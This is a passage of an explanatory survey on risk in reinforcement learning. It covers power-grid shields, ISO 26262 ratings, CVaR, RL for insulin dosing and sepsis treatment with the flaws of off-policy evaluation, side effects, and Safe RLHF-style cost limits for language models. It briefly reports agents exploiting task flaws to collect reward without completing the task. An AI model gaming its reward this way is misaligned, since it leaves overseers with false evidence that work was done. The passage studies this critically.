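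Malik's shield also predicts the next step with the simulator's own model, which no real grid operator has, so an operator would need a fast approximation. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) uses a neural network to predict the overload risk after each action and shortlist candidate actions. The method balances speed and control quality well, though specialised methods still perform better on its grid with 118 substations. An error in such a network could make a shield approve a dangerous action.

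### From the simulator to the world

Engineers often vary the simulated physics during training to prepare a policy for the differences between the simulator and the real world, a method called domain randomisation. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to their navigation task, the success rate of the robot trained with both the filter and the penalty fell by 1 percentage point without its filter, compared with 4.3 points for the robot trained with only the penalty.

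Randomisation covers only the differences that the designer thought to include. Marchesini and colleagues report a debate about how often grid operators can switch equipment without wearing it out. Their simulator limits repeated actions on the same line but otherwise imposes almost no penalty for switching, so an agent may learn to switch far more often than an operator would allow. They call for more realistic simulators before anyone uses such agents on a real grid.

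### Severity, exposure and controllability

Road vehicles have a safety standard, ISO 26262, that represents risk quite differently from a barrier function. Engineers list hazardous events, each of which combines a malfunction with a driving situation. They then rate each event on three scales, which *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries).
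- Exposure runs from E0 (the situation almost never occurs) to E4 (it occurs very frequently).
- Controllability runs up to C3 and rates how hard it would be for an average driver to avoid the harm.

The ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, though minor hazards carry no special safety requirement. S3, E4 and C3 together give level D, and lowering one rating by a step generally lowers the level by a step. Suppose a brake failure in city traffic rates S3 and E4. The level is B if a driver could easily prevent the harm (C1), but D if nobody is at the wheel (C3). The level sets how rigorously engineers must develop and test the part (*An Analysis of ISO 26262*, 2017), but it does not help a car choose between two actions.

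Controllability makes little sense without a driver. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes replacing it at higher levels of automation with a rating for "transferability" plus a penalty for poor "predictability", up to a maximum of 3. The two terms represent control from inside and outside the vehicle, respectively.

Reinforcement learning also fits poorly with ISO 26262's definition of a hazard as a source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that this definition implicitly treats a system as safe if it works exactly as designed. A robot that has learned to take route B is not malfunctioning when it crashes there. Another standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards in systems that work as designed, but according to *Risk Management Core* (2023) it mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for evaluating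 risk.

### What a 0-or-1 cost leaves out

Many constrained agents receive a cost of 1 in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, which doesn't measure severity. A robot that hits a wall at 4 m/s has 64 times the kinetic energy it would have at 0.5 m/s, but both collisions receive a cost of 1. The agent therefore has no incentive to slow down before an unavoidable collision. The signal also doesn't capture near misses, since passing a child at 2 centimetres receives the same cost as passing at 2 metres.

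A simulator preserves exposure if it presents each situation as often as it occurs on the street, but it may still misrepresent controllability. If the simulated cyclists always swerve in time, an agent can learn to pull out in front of them without penalty.

Graded or separate costs restore some of the information about severity that a 0-or-1 cost leaves out. Enwerem and colleagues gave their robot one cost for crossing a restricted zone and a different one for hitting an obstacle. The reward in RL2Grid falls further as an overload grows. A 0-or-1 cost still lets people forbid collisions without agreeing on how bad each one is. Leaving out severity does no harm if the agent never collides, but few learned policies avoid collisions entirely.

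Severity also depends on who or what can count as harmed. ISO 26262 counts only harm to people, so a crash that destroys a delivery robot but hurts nobody rates S0. In the mapping study, the same crash would count as fatal. The study found that the agent itself was the main victim of most risk factors, so an agent trained on those problems may learn to protect itself but not bystanders.

Protecting a pedestrian also requires a different barrier function from protecting the robot against a wall. The robot takes 2 seconds and 4 metres to stop from 4 m/s, and a pedestrian walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers another 3 metres in that time, so the robot needs 7 metres. If a parked van hides the pedestrian, the filter cannot measure the distance between them. The designer can instead measure h from the nearest place where someone could step out, but this makes the robot slow down beside every van.

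### Risk measures or hard limits

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, argue that robots should use the kind of risk measure that finance has adopted. They define risk as the deposit that an imagined agency would require from a robot's owner to cover whatever costs the robot may cause. A risk-neutral agency would ask for the mean cost, and an extremely cautious one for the worst possible cost. They note that a car whose goal is never to crash "would never leave the garage", and look for measures between the mean and the worst case.

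They want the deposit to satisfy the four coherence axioms and two more. When two costs always rise and fall together, the deposit for both should equal the sum of their separate deposits, and two tasks with the same distribution of costs should require the same deposit. CVaR satisfies all six axioms, while mean-variance and VaR do not.

This argument is persuasive for repairs, fuel and delays, which an owner can pay for, but weaker for injuries. Majumdar and Pavone assume that all costs are in money, and under their last axiom the deposit does not depend on who bears them. A repair bill of 10,000 dollars therefore counts the same as 10,000 dollars of harm to a pedestrian who never agreed to the risk.

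They accept some exceptions. A limit on probability suits yes-or-no events such as collisions, and a worst-case criterion can suit low-level control, such as following a planned path. They also doubt whether diversification is meaningful in such control, because a humanoid robot cannot keep its balance and direct its gaze as separate tasks.

Hard limits are also easier to enforce and inspect. A filter can act before the harm occurs, without estimating the tail. An inspector can test on a track whether a robot stops in time, but checking its CVaR at α = 0.001 would take many thousands of runs. But a limit does not rank the actions that satisfy it, and it gives no guidance when an outage has made every action unsafe.

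The delivery robot could use both, with a filter that preserves its ability to stop and CVaR to choose among the permitted routes. The designer would still have to judge probabilities when setting the hard limit. If the brakes can slow the robot at 1 m/s² on 99.9 percent of surfaces, a filter that assumes this figure may fail on the remaining 0.1 percent. Assuming weaker braking would reduce that risk but make every delivery slower.

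## Risk in medicine

Law and medical ethics largely rule out exploration in medicine, because an agent that tried treatments at random would be experimenting on patients. Researchers instead train agents on simulated patients or on records of past treatment.

The patient bears the harm of a bad treatment, and death is irreversible. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, point out that a patient will have a knee replacement only once or twice. The range of possible results may therefore matter more to that patient than the average over hundreds of operations. The range may also matter more than the average to someone who owns a single irreplaceable robot.

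Outcomes can also arrive late, which makes it hard to tell which decisions helped. Doctors in intensive care may change a treatment every few hours but not know for weeks whether the patient will survive. Insulin dosing is easier in this respect because every glucose reading gives prompt feedback.

### Glucose readings as a risk score

People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin to lower their blood glucose. A reading of 10 mmol/L or more is too high, and one of 3.9 or less is too low. Very low glucose can cause unconsciousness or death within hours, while high glucose usually does its damage more slowly. The reward that Keramati and colleagues used therefore falls twice as steeply below a target of 6 as above it. For a reading g,

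reward = −(g − 6)²/5 if g is below 6, and −(g − 6)²/10 otherwise

A glucose reading of 3 receives a penalty of 1.8 and a reading of 9 receives 0.9, although both are 3 away from the target of 6. But glucose can fall at most 6 below the target, while it can rise much further above it. Even a reading of zero, which nobody could survive, receives a penalty of only 7.2, about the same as a reading of 14.5.

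To count severe episodes, Keramati and colleagues used a separate risk score by Clarke and Kovatchev. The usual form of this score takes glucose b in mg/dL, which is about 18 times the value in mmol/L:

risk = 10 × f², where f = 1.509 × ((ln b)^1.084 − 5.381)

The logarithm stretches the lower end of the scale, so a small drop in an already low reading adds a lot of risk.

| Reading (mmol/L) | Penalty in the reward | Clarke–Kovatchev risk |
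|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 | 44 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 5 |
| 15 | 8.1 | 27 |

The two scores differ on whether a reading of 2 or 15 is worse. An agent trained on the reward would accept a reading of 2 to avoid one of 15, although 2 is the more urgent emergency. Training for CVaR would not correct this, because CVaR is calculated from the same reward.

### Learning insulin doses on simulated patients

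Keramati and colleagues trained agents to maximise CVaR at α = 0.25 in a diabetes simulator. It was an open-source version of one that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved as a substitute for certain pre-clinical trials. Each run had 200 steps and five meals, and after each meal the agent chose one of six insulin doses. The researchers added random noise to the dose and delayed some injections by up to five steps.

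Their new algorithm makes the agent optimistic about doses it has seldom tried. If F(x) is the estimated probability of a return of x or less, and the agent has tried the dose n times in that state, the algorithm replaces F(x) with

max(F(x) − c/√n, 0)

for every x below the highest possible return. With c = 0.5 and 25 trials, this moves the worst tenth of the estimated returns to the highest possible value. After 2,500 trials it moves only the worst hundredth. The agent therefore tries unfamiliar doses early on but becomes more cautious as evidence accumulates.

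They tuned the algorithm on one simulated adult and tested it on three others, with ten training runs each. The table gives the percentage of episodes during learning in which glucose became dangerously high or low. The comparison agent also maximised CVaR but explored by taking random actions.

| Simulated patient | Random exploration | Optimistic exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Adult 3 | 11.2 | 4.2 |
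| Adult 4 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Adult 5 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The new method roughly halved severe episodes, but even in the best result, 14 of every 1,000 episodes were severe. Keramati and colleagues say the method suits settings where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic, which limits its use on real patients.

The experiment also doesn't show that optimizing CVaR makes insulin dosing safer than optimizing the mean, because both agents optimized CVaR. Keramati and colleagues left out a risk-neutral agent because it optimizes a different objective, but counting its severe episodes would still have been informative.

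The researchers also tested the algorithm on an HIV treatment simulator, where the agent chose among four drug options every 20 days. The original simulator was deterministic, so optimizing CVaR led to the same policy as optimizing the mean until they made the drugs' effectiveness vary at random. The worst outcomes in this test therefore depended on noise they had chosen.

### Turning sepsis records into a decision process

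Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), among other things, but the best doses are uncertain. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained an agent to recommend these doses. They used records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and turned them into an MDP as follows:

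1. Divide up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps, each with 48 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results.
2. Group similar steps into 750 states, and add two final states for survival and death.
3. Divide the doses of each treatment into five levels, from none to the highest quarter, which gives 25 possible actions.
4. Count how often each action led from one state to another, leaving out actions that doctors took fewer than five times in a state.
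5. Give a reward of 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 otherwise, and calculate the policy with the highest expected return.

The resulting agent, the AI Clinician, recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Komorowski and colleagues evaluated it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. They estimated its value at 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors, and found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched its recommendations.

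The value of 84.5 comes from off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would perform from records of patients treated under another. No doctor followed the agent's advice in this test. Without discounting, a value of 84.5 would mean that about 8 percent of patients die, roughly half the 16.4 percent who died in those hospitals, and with discounting the implied death rate would be even lower. This would be an extraordinary improvement, since Komorowski and colleagues write that all attempts to develop new sepsis treatments over the previous 10 to 15 years had failed to reduce mortality.

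### Why records are a weak test of a new policy

A common form of off-policy evaluation, importance sampling, gives each patient a weight. For every step, the method divides the new policy's probability of choosing the recorded treatment by the doctors' probability of choosing it, and the weight w is the product of these ratios. The estimated value of the policy is

(1/N) × the sum, over all N patients, of w × R

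where R is the patient's return. If the new policy always recommends a single treatment, one disagreement makes the weight zero. Suppose doctors choose the recommended treatment half the time and a stay lasts 13 steps. Only one patient in 8,192 would then receive the recommended treatment throughout, and that patient would have a weight of 8,192.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained a similar policy on the same Boston database. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had a weight above zero. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always picked the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients. The evidence is therefore weakest where a policy departs from what doctors do, which is also where it could offer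 something new.

With one estimator, never giving either treatment appeared to be the best policy because only patients who had received neither treatment had non-zero weights, and doctors usually withhold both from low-risk patients. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) warns that an agent that withheld treatment from all critical patients could get a misleadingly high score for a similar reason. The paper leaves out statistical off-policy evaluation.

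Komorowski and colleagues avoided zero weights by assuming that the AI Clinician takes its recommended action 99 percent of the time and one of the other 24 actions 1 percent of the time. If that 1 percent is spread evenly, each treatment decision that differs from the recommendation makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than an equally common decision that matches it would. Patients whose treatment closely matched the recommendations still dominate the estimate.

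Low mortality among patients whose doses matched a learned policy's recommendations is also weak evidence for the policy. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses. Mortality was lowest at zero gap for their learned policy, but also for a random policy and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends small doses will appear to match the survivors.

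A more cautious approach is to estimate a policy's worst value if the records misstate the transition probabilities by a limited amount. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) does this on a sepsis simulator, using a parameter Λ to set the permitted error. One estimator's median value fell from 0.53 at Λ = 1, which allows no error, to 0.34 at Λ = 4. Another estimator's value rose from 0.39 to 0.53 between Λ = 1 and Λ = 2. A true worst case cannot improve as Λ increases, so this rise must come from estimation error.

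Gottesman and colleagues recommend considering only treatments that doctors have used often enough to evaluate, and keeping new policies close to current practice. They also suggest offering doctors several good options, which would let more patients count towards the evaluation. These restrictions make the estimates more reliable but limit an agent to proposing modest changes.

### Six survivors and a large dose

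Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and compared its recommendations with patients' medical notes. One patient was recovering well from heart surgery. The most common treatment for patients in her state was 30 ml of fluid and no vasopressor, but the agent recommended 848 ml of fluid and a vasopressor.

In the records, doctors had given the recommended treatment to six patients in this state, and all six survived. They had given the common treatment to 161, of whom 13 died, so the agent rated the recommended treatment higher. But even if both treatments had the same 8 percent death rate, all six patients would survive about 60 percent of the time. The rule that removes treatments seen fewer than five times does little to prevent this kind of mistake.

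Ji and colleagues then examined the 100 states in which doctors most rarely chose the agent's preferred treatment. The records for each state contained, on average, 6.4 examples of that treatment and 154.5 of the most common one. In 99 of these states, doctors usually gave no vasopressor, but the agent recommended a vasopressor in 87 of them.

The model also predicted that patients would leave intensive care too early. Records stop after 20 steps, and the researchers treated the end of each record as a direct move to survival or death. The model therefore learned that even a critically ill patient might be discharged at any moment. In 53 percent of its simulated stays that ended in survival, the patient was still on vasopressors at the end, compared with 5 percent in the training records. A follow-up by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician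 and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, gave more details of their method. According to Ji and colleagues, it compared only the average length of stay, which may not reveal this error.

The states used to represent patients can depend on arbitrary choices. When Gottesman and colleagues grouped the same patients into 100 states from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed on only 26 percent of treatments.

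### Harm hidden by the average

A policy can save lives on average and still harm the sickest patients. Suppose a hospital has 900 moderately ill patients, of whom 10 percent die, and 100 severely ill patients, of whom 50 percent die. A new policy lowers the death rate to 7 percent among the moderately ill but raises it to 70 percent among the severely ill. Total deaths fall from 140 to 133, although 20 more severely ill patients die.

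CVaR would not reveal this harm. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of patients all die under both policies, so if survival is worth 100 and death −100, both policies have a CVaR of −100. A separate limit on each group's death rate would rule out the new policy. However, the designer would have to choose the groups in advance and would have fewer records for each.

Gottesman and colleagues observed this danger in learned policies, which tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the highest scores on SOFA, a measure of organ failure. Doctors treat most of these patients aggressively, and many die anyway. Because the records included almost no such patients who went untreated, the algorithm had little evidence of how badly they would do, and it rated withholding treatment above options with known poor results. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) also describes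 a learned policy that recommended less aggressive treatment for patients with severe sepsis.

### What the reward counts as harm

The AI Clinician receives the same reward for every patient who survives 90 days, whether the patient recovers fully or needs dialysis for life. Its measure of risk therefore excludes lasting disability.

The cut-off date also matters. In the Boston records, 11.3 percent of patients died in hospital and 18.9 percent died within 90 days. A reward based on hospital deaths would count about two in five of the patients who died within 90 days as survivors. Komorowski and colleagues had to use hospital deaths to test on records from other hospitals, because those records did not include later deaths.

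Organ scores such as SOFA can provide a reward at every step, so the agent gets earlier feedback on whether a treatment is helping. However, Gottesman and colleagues warn that short-term goals may not correlate strongly with survival. An agent rewarded for normal blood pressure, for example, might keep giving vasopressors even when their side effects outweigh the benefit.

For some patients, survival is no longer the main goal. Ji and colleagues describe a man with advanced lung cancer for whom every simulated run predicted survival, although fluids and vasopressors cannot treat a tumour. In reality, the patient, his family and his doctors eventually chose comfort over further aggressive treatment. The AI Clinician's reward would count that choice as a failure. Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients whose treatment had apparently been withdrawn, but only if they died within 24 hours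 of the end of the data.

The set of actions available to an agent can also distort its policy. When Gottesman and colleagues let an agent decide only when to put patients on a ventilator, it used ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did. The overuse disappeared once the agent could also give fluids and vasopressors.

### Medical dead ends

A medical dead end is a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. The patient is still alive, and doctors still have decisions to make. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) tried to find these states in sepsis records. They wanted to identify treatments to avoid, which they considered more realistic with limited data than finding the best treatment.

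The method learns two value functions without discounting. The first, Q_D, uses a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else. If its values are exact, −Q_D(s, a) is the lowest possible probability of death after treatment a, assuming the best available care from then on. In a dead end, this probability is 1 for every treatment. The second function, Q_R, uses a reward of 1 for recovery and gives the highest possible probability of recovery. It is used to check for errors in the first.

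Fatemi and colleagues use Q_D to limit how often a policy may choose a treatment:

π(a | s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

If a treatment leads to death at least 80 percent of the time even with the best later care, the policy may choose it at most 20 percent of the time. The rule limits each treatment separately, so it would let the policy choose a treatment with an unavoidable 50 percent risk of death up to half the time, even if another treatment were safe. In a dead end it would forbid every treatment, so it can only guide decisions made earlier.

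The neural networks were trained on most of a set of 19,611 patients, of whom 1,881 died, and tested on 2,660 other survivors and 282 others who died. A patient received a red flag when the median Q_D over the 25 treatments was below −0.25 or the median Q_R was below 0.75. A red flag can therefore mean an estimated death risk of only about 25 percent, whereas a dead end is defined by certain death.

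About 33 percent of the patients who died had a red flag that lasted more than eight hours, compared with 0.5 percent of survivors. If these percentages refer to all the test patients, they correspond to about 92 deaths and 13 survivors, so roughly one in eight patients with a lasting red flag survived. Fatemi and colleagues warn that nobody should use the flags alone to deny treatment.

Fatemi and colleagues also studied 151 patients with long enough records before and after their first flag. The estimated values began to drop four to eight hours before the flag, and the treatments that doctors gave had clearly lower values than the five treatments with the highest values. They suggest that better treatments were available. But the values were estimated from past records, and nobody tested whether the alternatives would have saved any of these patients.

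A dead end in the data can also result from doctors' decisions. The study's definition of death includes cases where doctors disconnected life support or a patient asked to stop treatment. If doctors often stop treating patients in a given state, nearly all of those patients will die, and the network may learn that the state is a dead end even if further treatment could have saved some of them. Fatemi and colleagues did not test the method on another hospital's data, ask clinicians to review its advice, or examine how it performs for different demographic groups.

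*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaces the single estimates with distributions of returns, so treatments can be judged by a tail measure such as CVaR. If the distributions were exact, this would only change the sensitivity of the flags. The return in the first function is either −1 or 0, so if the probability of death is p, the CVaR is −p/α until it reaches −1. At α = 0.5, a threshold of −0.25 would flag a patient with a 12.5 percent risk of death. This would flag patients earlier, but it would also flag more survivors. Any further benefit would have to come from better estimates.

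### The missing trials

Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2018 that their work would need prospective evaluation in clinical trials. As of October 2026, no published prospective trial appears to have shown whether the AI Clinician or a dead-end method reduces deaths.

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) took a smaller step towards clinical use by studying how clinicians respond to such recommendations. It introduced the AI Clinician Explorer, an interface that displays past patients' records and the model's recommendations. This kind of research can show whether doctors accept a recommendation, but not whether following it helps the patient. The 2026 preprint *A Systematic Review of Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Risk Assessment*, which covers healthcare among other fields, still lists the gap between theoretical guarantees and actual reliability as a major problem.

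A trial would need about 5,800 patients in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in 90-day mortality from 19 to 17 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting harm to a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the patients would take many more patients, unless the harm were much larger than the average benefit.

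## Risk in AI systems

Much of the work on risk in AI began with games, where an agent can fail millions of times during training without harming anyone. An agent in a hospital cannot learn this way because its mistakes could kill patients. The work has since moved to language models, whose answers can harm the people who read them, and to agents that can act on other people's computers.

### Deaths that cost nothing

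Half of the 72 papers in the mapping study included at least one danger with no real-world severity. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues give grid worlds and video games as the usual examples. Two common grid worlds are cliff world, where the agent walks near an edge, and frozen lake, where it crosses slippery ice with holes. A fall ends the run, and the next run starts at once.

Simulated deaths cause no real damage, so researchers can take measurements that would be too dangerous with real machines. An accident with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per run happens about 100 times in a million runs, which is enough to compare two algorithms. Researchers can also let an untrained agent explore without protection and count how many deaths a safer method would have prevented.

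In a game, the designer has already decided which states are deadly and programmed the game to report every death. Outside a game, someone has to notice the danger first. Agents trained on games also learn to pursue the score, and Villalobos-Arias and colleagues warn that agents often exploit flaws in a task to collect reward without completing it.

### Side effects

An agent can also complete its task while doing damage that the score does not record. AI researchers call this a side effect, and the mapping study calls it pollution. Its example is a bottle-carrying task from a 2021 paper by Vamplew and colleagues, *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*. An agent that drops bottles leaves broken glass, which makes it harder to earn rewards later and which someone has to sweep up.

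Suppose the agent has to carry two bottles along a corridor four steps long. It earns 10 for each bottle it delivers and loses 1 for each step. Carrying one bottle at a time takes 12 steps and returns 20 − 12 = 8. Carrying both at once takes 4 steps but breaks one bottle 10 percent of the time, so the mean return is

0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 − 4 = 15

A risk-neutral agent carries both. The reward accounts for the lost delivery but not for the glass on the floor. A penalty above 70 for broken glass would change the agent's choice, but the designer would need separate penalties for a scratched wall and a blocked door.

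*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argues for a general solution to side effects, because they are similar across many tasks. For example, knocking over furniture is probably bad whatever the agent is trying to do. The paper suggests penalising any change to the environment or giving the agent a limited budget of change. The budget would work like the cost limit in a constrained MDP.

Penalizing an agent for changing its environment is difficult because someone must decide what counts as a change. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), most methods compare the environment with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing, and the result is likely to depend on how they measure the difference. For example, if the measure counts bottles that have moved, delivering two bottles scores 2, the same as delivering one and breaking the other. The agent would have no reason to be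 careful, and a large enough penalty would stop it from delivering anything.

For an agent that delivers bottles, counting only irreversible changes as harm works better than counting every change, because someone can carry a delivered bottle back but cannot restore a broken one. *AI Safety Gridworlds* tests for this kind of harm with a puzzle based on the game Sokoban, in which the agent can push a box but not pull it, so a box in a corner stays there. But some tasks, such as baking bread, require irreversible changes, so the rule still needs exceptions.

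Larger environments add another problem, because they change even when the agent does nothing. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) presented a more complex test environment and described side effects as a large, unsolved problem. It concluded that existing measures of impact needed more research before they could work in large, changing worlds.

The mapping study found little work on such harm. The 20 risk factors that mainly harmed the environment came from only four papers.

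### Learning from people's preferences

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to every question, so developers of language models learn the reward from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score R such that

P(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

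If the scores differ by 2, people should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 88 percent of the time. The language model then learns to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

Text generation by a language model is a Markov decision process in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. The next state is certain once the model has chosen a token, so the randomness comes from the prompts that people send and the model's random choice of tokens. The distribution of harm therefore depends heavily on which prompts the developer includes.

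A single score also has to combine helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. For example, a detailed answer to someone who wants to commit a murder is more helpful than a refusal but also far more harmful.

### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two qualities and treated harm as a cost with a limit. They describe their method as the first to combine safe reinforcement learning with RLHF. It works as follows:

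1. Paid raters mark each answer as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then rank pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
2. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings.
3. A cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. It gives harmful answers a positive cost C and harmless ones a negative cost.
4. The language model learns to maximise the mean reward while keeping the mean cost at or below −d, where d is a safety margin.
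5. A Lagrange multiplier balances the reward and the cost during training.

The researchers repeated this process three times, starting with Alpaca-7B, a small language model. From the second round on, they also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added those prompts to the training data.

Raters judged 53.08 percent of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 percent of the final model's. On the usual Elo scale, people's ratings imply that they would find the final model more helpful than Alpaca-7B in about 89 percent of comparisons and less harmful in about 80 percent.

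The added prompts probably account for part of this improvement. A comparison with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, tests the multiplier better. Very high and very low weights improved either helpfulness or safety at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF. Raters also agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69 and 67 percent of the time) than when they gave one overall preference (62 percent).

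These results are three years old and come from a small model. Later methods have kept the separate reward and cost but changed other parts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and offers a method that meets it with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The method proposed in the 2026 paper leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model writes its answer.

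### What a limit on average harm permits

Dai and colleagues first set the goal of C ≤ 0 for every answer. They replaced it with a limit on the average of C because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that every possible answer is safe.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, show that a model can meet a limit on mean cost while still giving harmful answers. If its answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, the mean cost is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0 even though the second answer is harmful. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation".

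The problem is worse here than in the delivery robot's constrained MDP. There, a safe trip had a cost of 0, so safe trips could lower the average cost but never cancel out a crash. A language model's answer can have a negative cost if it is more harmless than it needs to be, so ninety-nine answers with a cost of −1 more than offset one with a cost of 50.

Peng and colleagues replace C with max(C, 0), so a safe answer can no longer offset a harmful one. The two answers then have costs of 0 and 5, and the average can reach 0 only if every answer is safe. Their algorithm, RePO, trains on helpfulness alone when an answer is safe and adds a penalty for harm when it is not. The penalty's weight can rise to a fixed maximum but never falls.

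The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF on two small models. It gives the percentage of safe answers according to the cost model and according to GPT-4, and the change in mean helpfulness score.

| Starting model | Method | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 44.0 | 23.7 | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6 | 51.2 | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.1 | 72.0 | +1.01 |
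| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 41.6 | 22.0 | – |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7 | 45.9 | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | 91.5 | 68.6 | +0.16 |

RePO did better on every measure but did not achieve its goal, since the cost model still classified 4 to 9 percent of its answers as unsafe. The cost model is also a lenient test because both methods trained against it. GPT-4, which was not used in training, classified many more answers as unsafe, but mostly on different prompts, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

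### Limits on the tail of harm

A limit on CVaR is less strict than a limit on every answer, because low-cost answers within the tail can still offset a harmful one. For the hundred answers above, the mean cost is −0.49, but the mean of the worst ten is (50 − 9)/10 = 4.1, so the model would fail a CVaR limit of 0 at α = 0.1. If the harmful answer had a cost of only 5, the mean of the worst ten would be −0.4, and the model would pass.

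Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of costs with that of the starting model. Let Q(q) be the cost at quantile q, so that Q(0.95) is the level that 5 percent of answers exceed. Their method, RAD, requires

the integral of w(q) × max(Q_start(q) − Q_new(q), 0) over q from 0 to 1 ≥ κ

The weights w(q) work like those of a spectral risk measure, so placing them on the highest quantiles alone corresponds to CVaR.

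This condition counts only improvements, not deterioration. Suppose a new model lowers the cost by 30 in the better half of the distribution and raises it by 10 in the worse half. With equal weights, the integral is 15, so the model passes at κ = 10 although its worst answers have become more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chosen risk measure improves by at least κ if no deterioration occurs. Otherwise, the guaranteed improvement is κ minus the weighted deterioration, which is 10 − 5 = 5 here. They say the deterioration typically approaches zero as training finishes.

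They trained a 3-billion-parameter model three times for each set of weights. The table compares the results with Safe RLHF. The second column gives the percentage of answers that were safe according to the cost model. The others show how often GPT-4o-mini judged an answer less or more harmful than Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The remaining comparisons were ties. The figures after ± are standard deviations across the three runs.

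| Weights | Safe answers | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF itself | 93 ± 0 | – | – |
| Equal | 92 ± 5 | 38.0 ± 6.9 | 39.8 ± 8.4 |
| One quantile (VaR) | 88 ± 10 | 39.6 ± 10.6 | 31.8 ± 9.7 |
| Tail only (CVaR) | 97 ± 0 | 28.6 ± 7.8 | 24.9 ± 6.6 |
| Rising gradually (power) | 96 ± 1 | 30.4 ± 2.0 | 20.7 ± 2.7 |

The CVaR version produced more safe answers than Safe RLHF and reduced the cost of its worst answers, but its average cost was higher and the reward model usually scored its answers as less helpful. Its small lead on HarmBench could easily be due to chance. The power weights, which rise gradually towards the worst answers, look like the better compromise. They kept helpfulness close to Safe RLHF's, and their lead on HarmBench was large compared with the variation between runs, although there were only three runs.

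All these distributions depend on the training prompts. If only one prompt in 10,000 asks for help with a weapon, the worst 5 percent of answers will contain 499 other answers for every one about weapons. A prompt's frequency in the training data is also a poor guide to how often it will cause harm, because someone who finds a prompt that produces a harmful answer can send it again and share it with others.

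### Drift as a kind of risk

Some papers on "risk-aware" language models use "risk" to mean something other than harm. In *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), it means the possibility that training moves a model too far from its starting point and damages abilities it already had. Its method builds on direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model.

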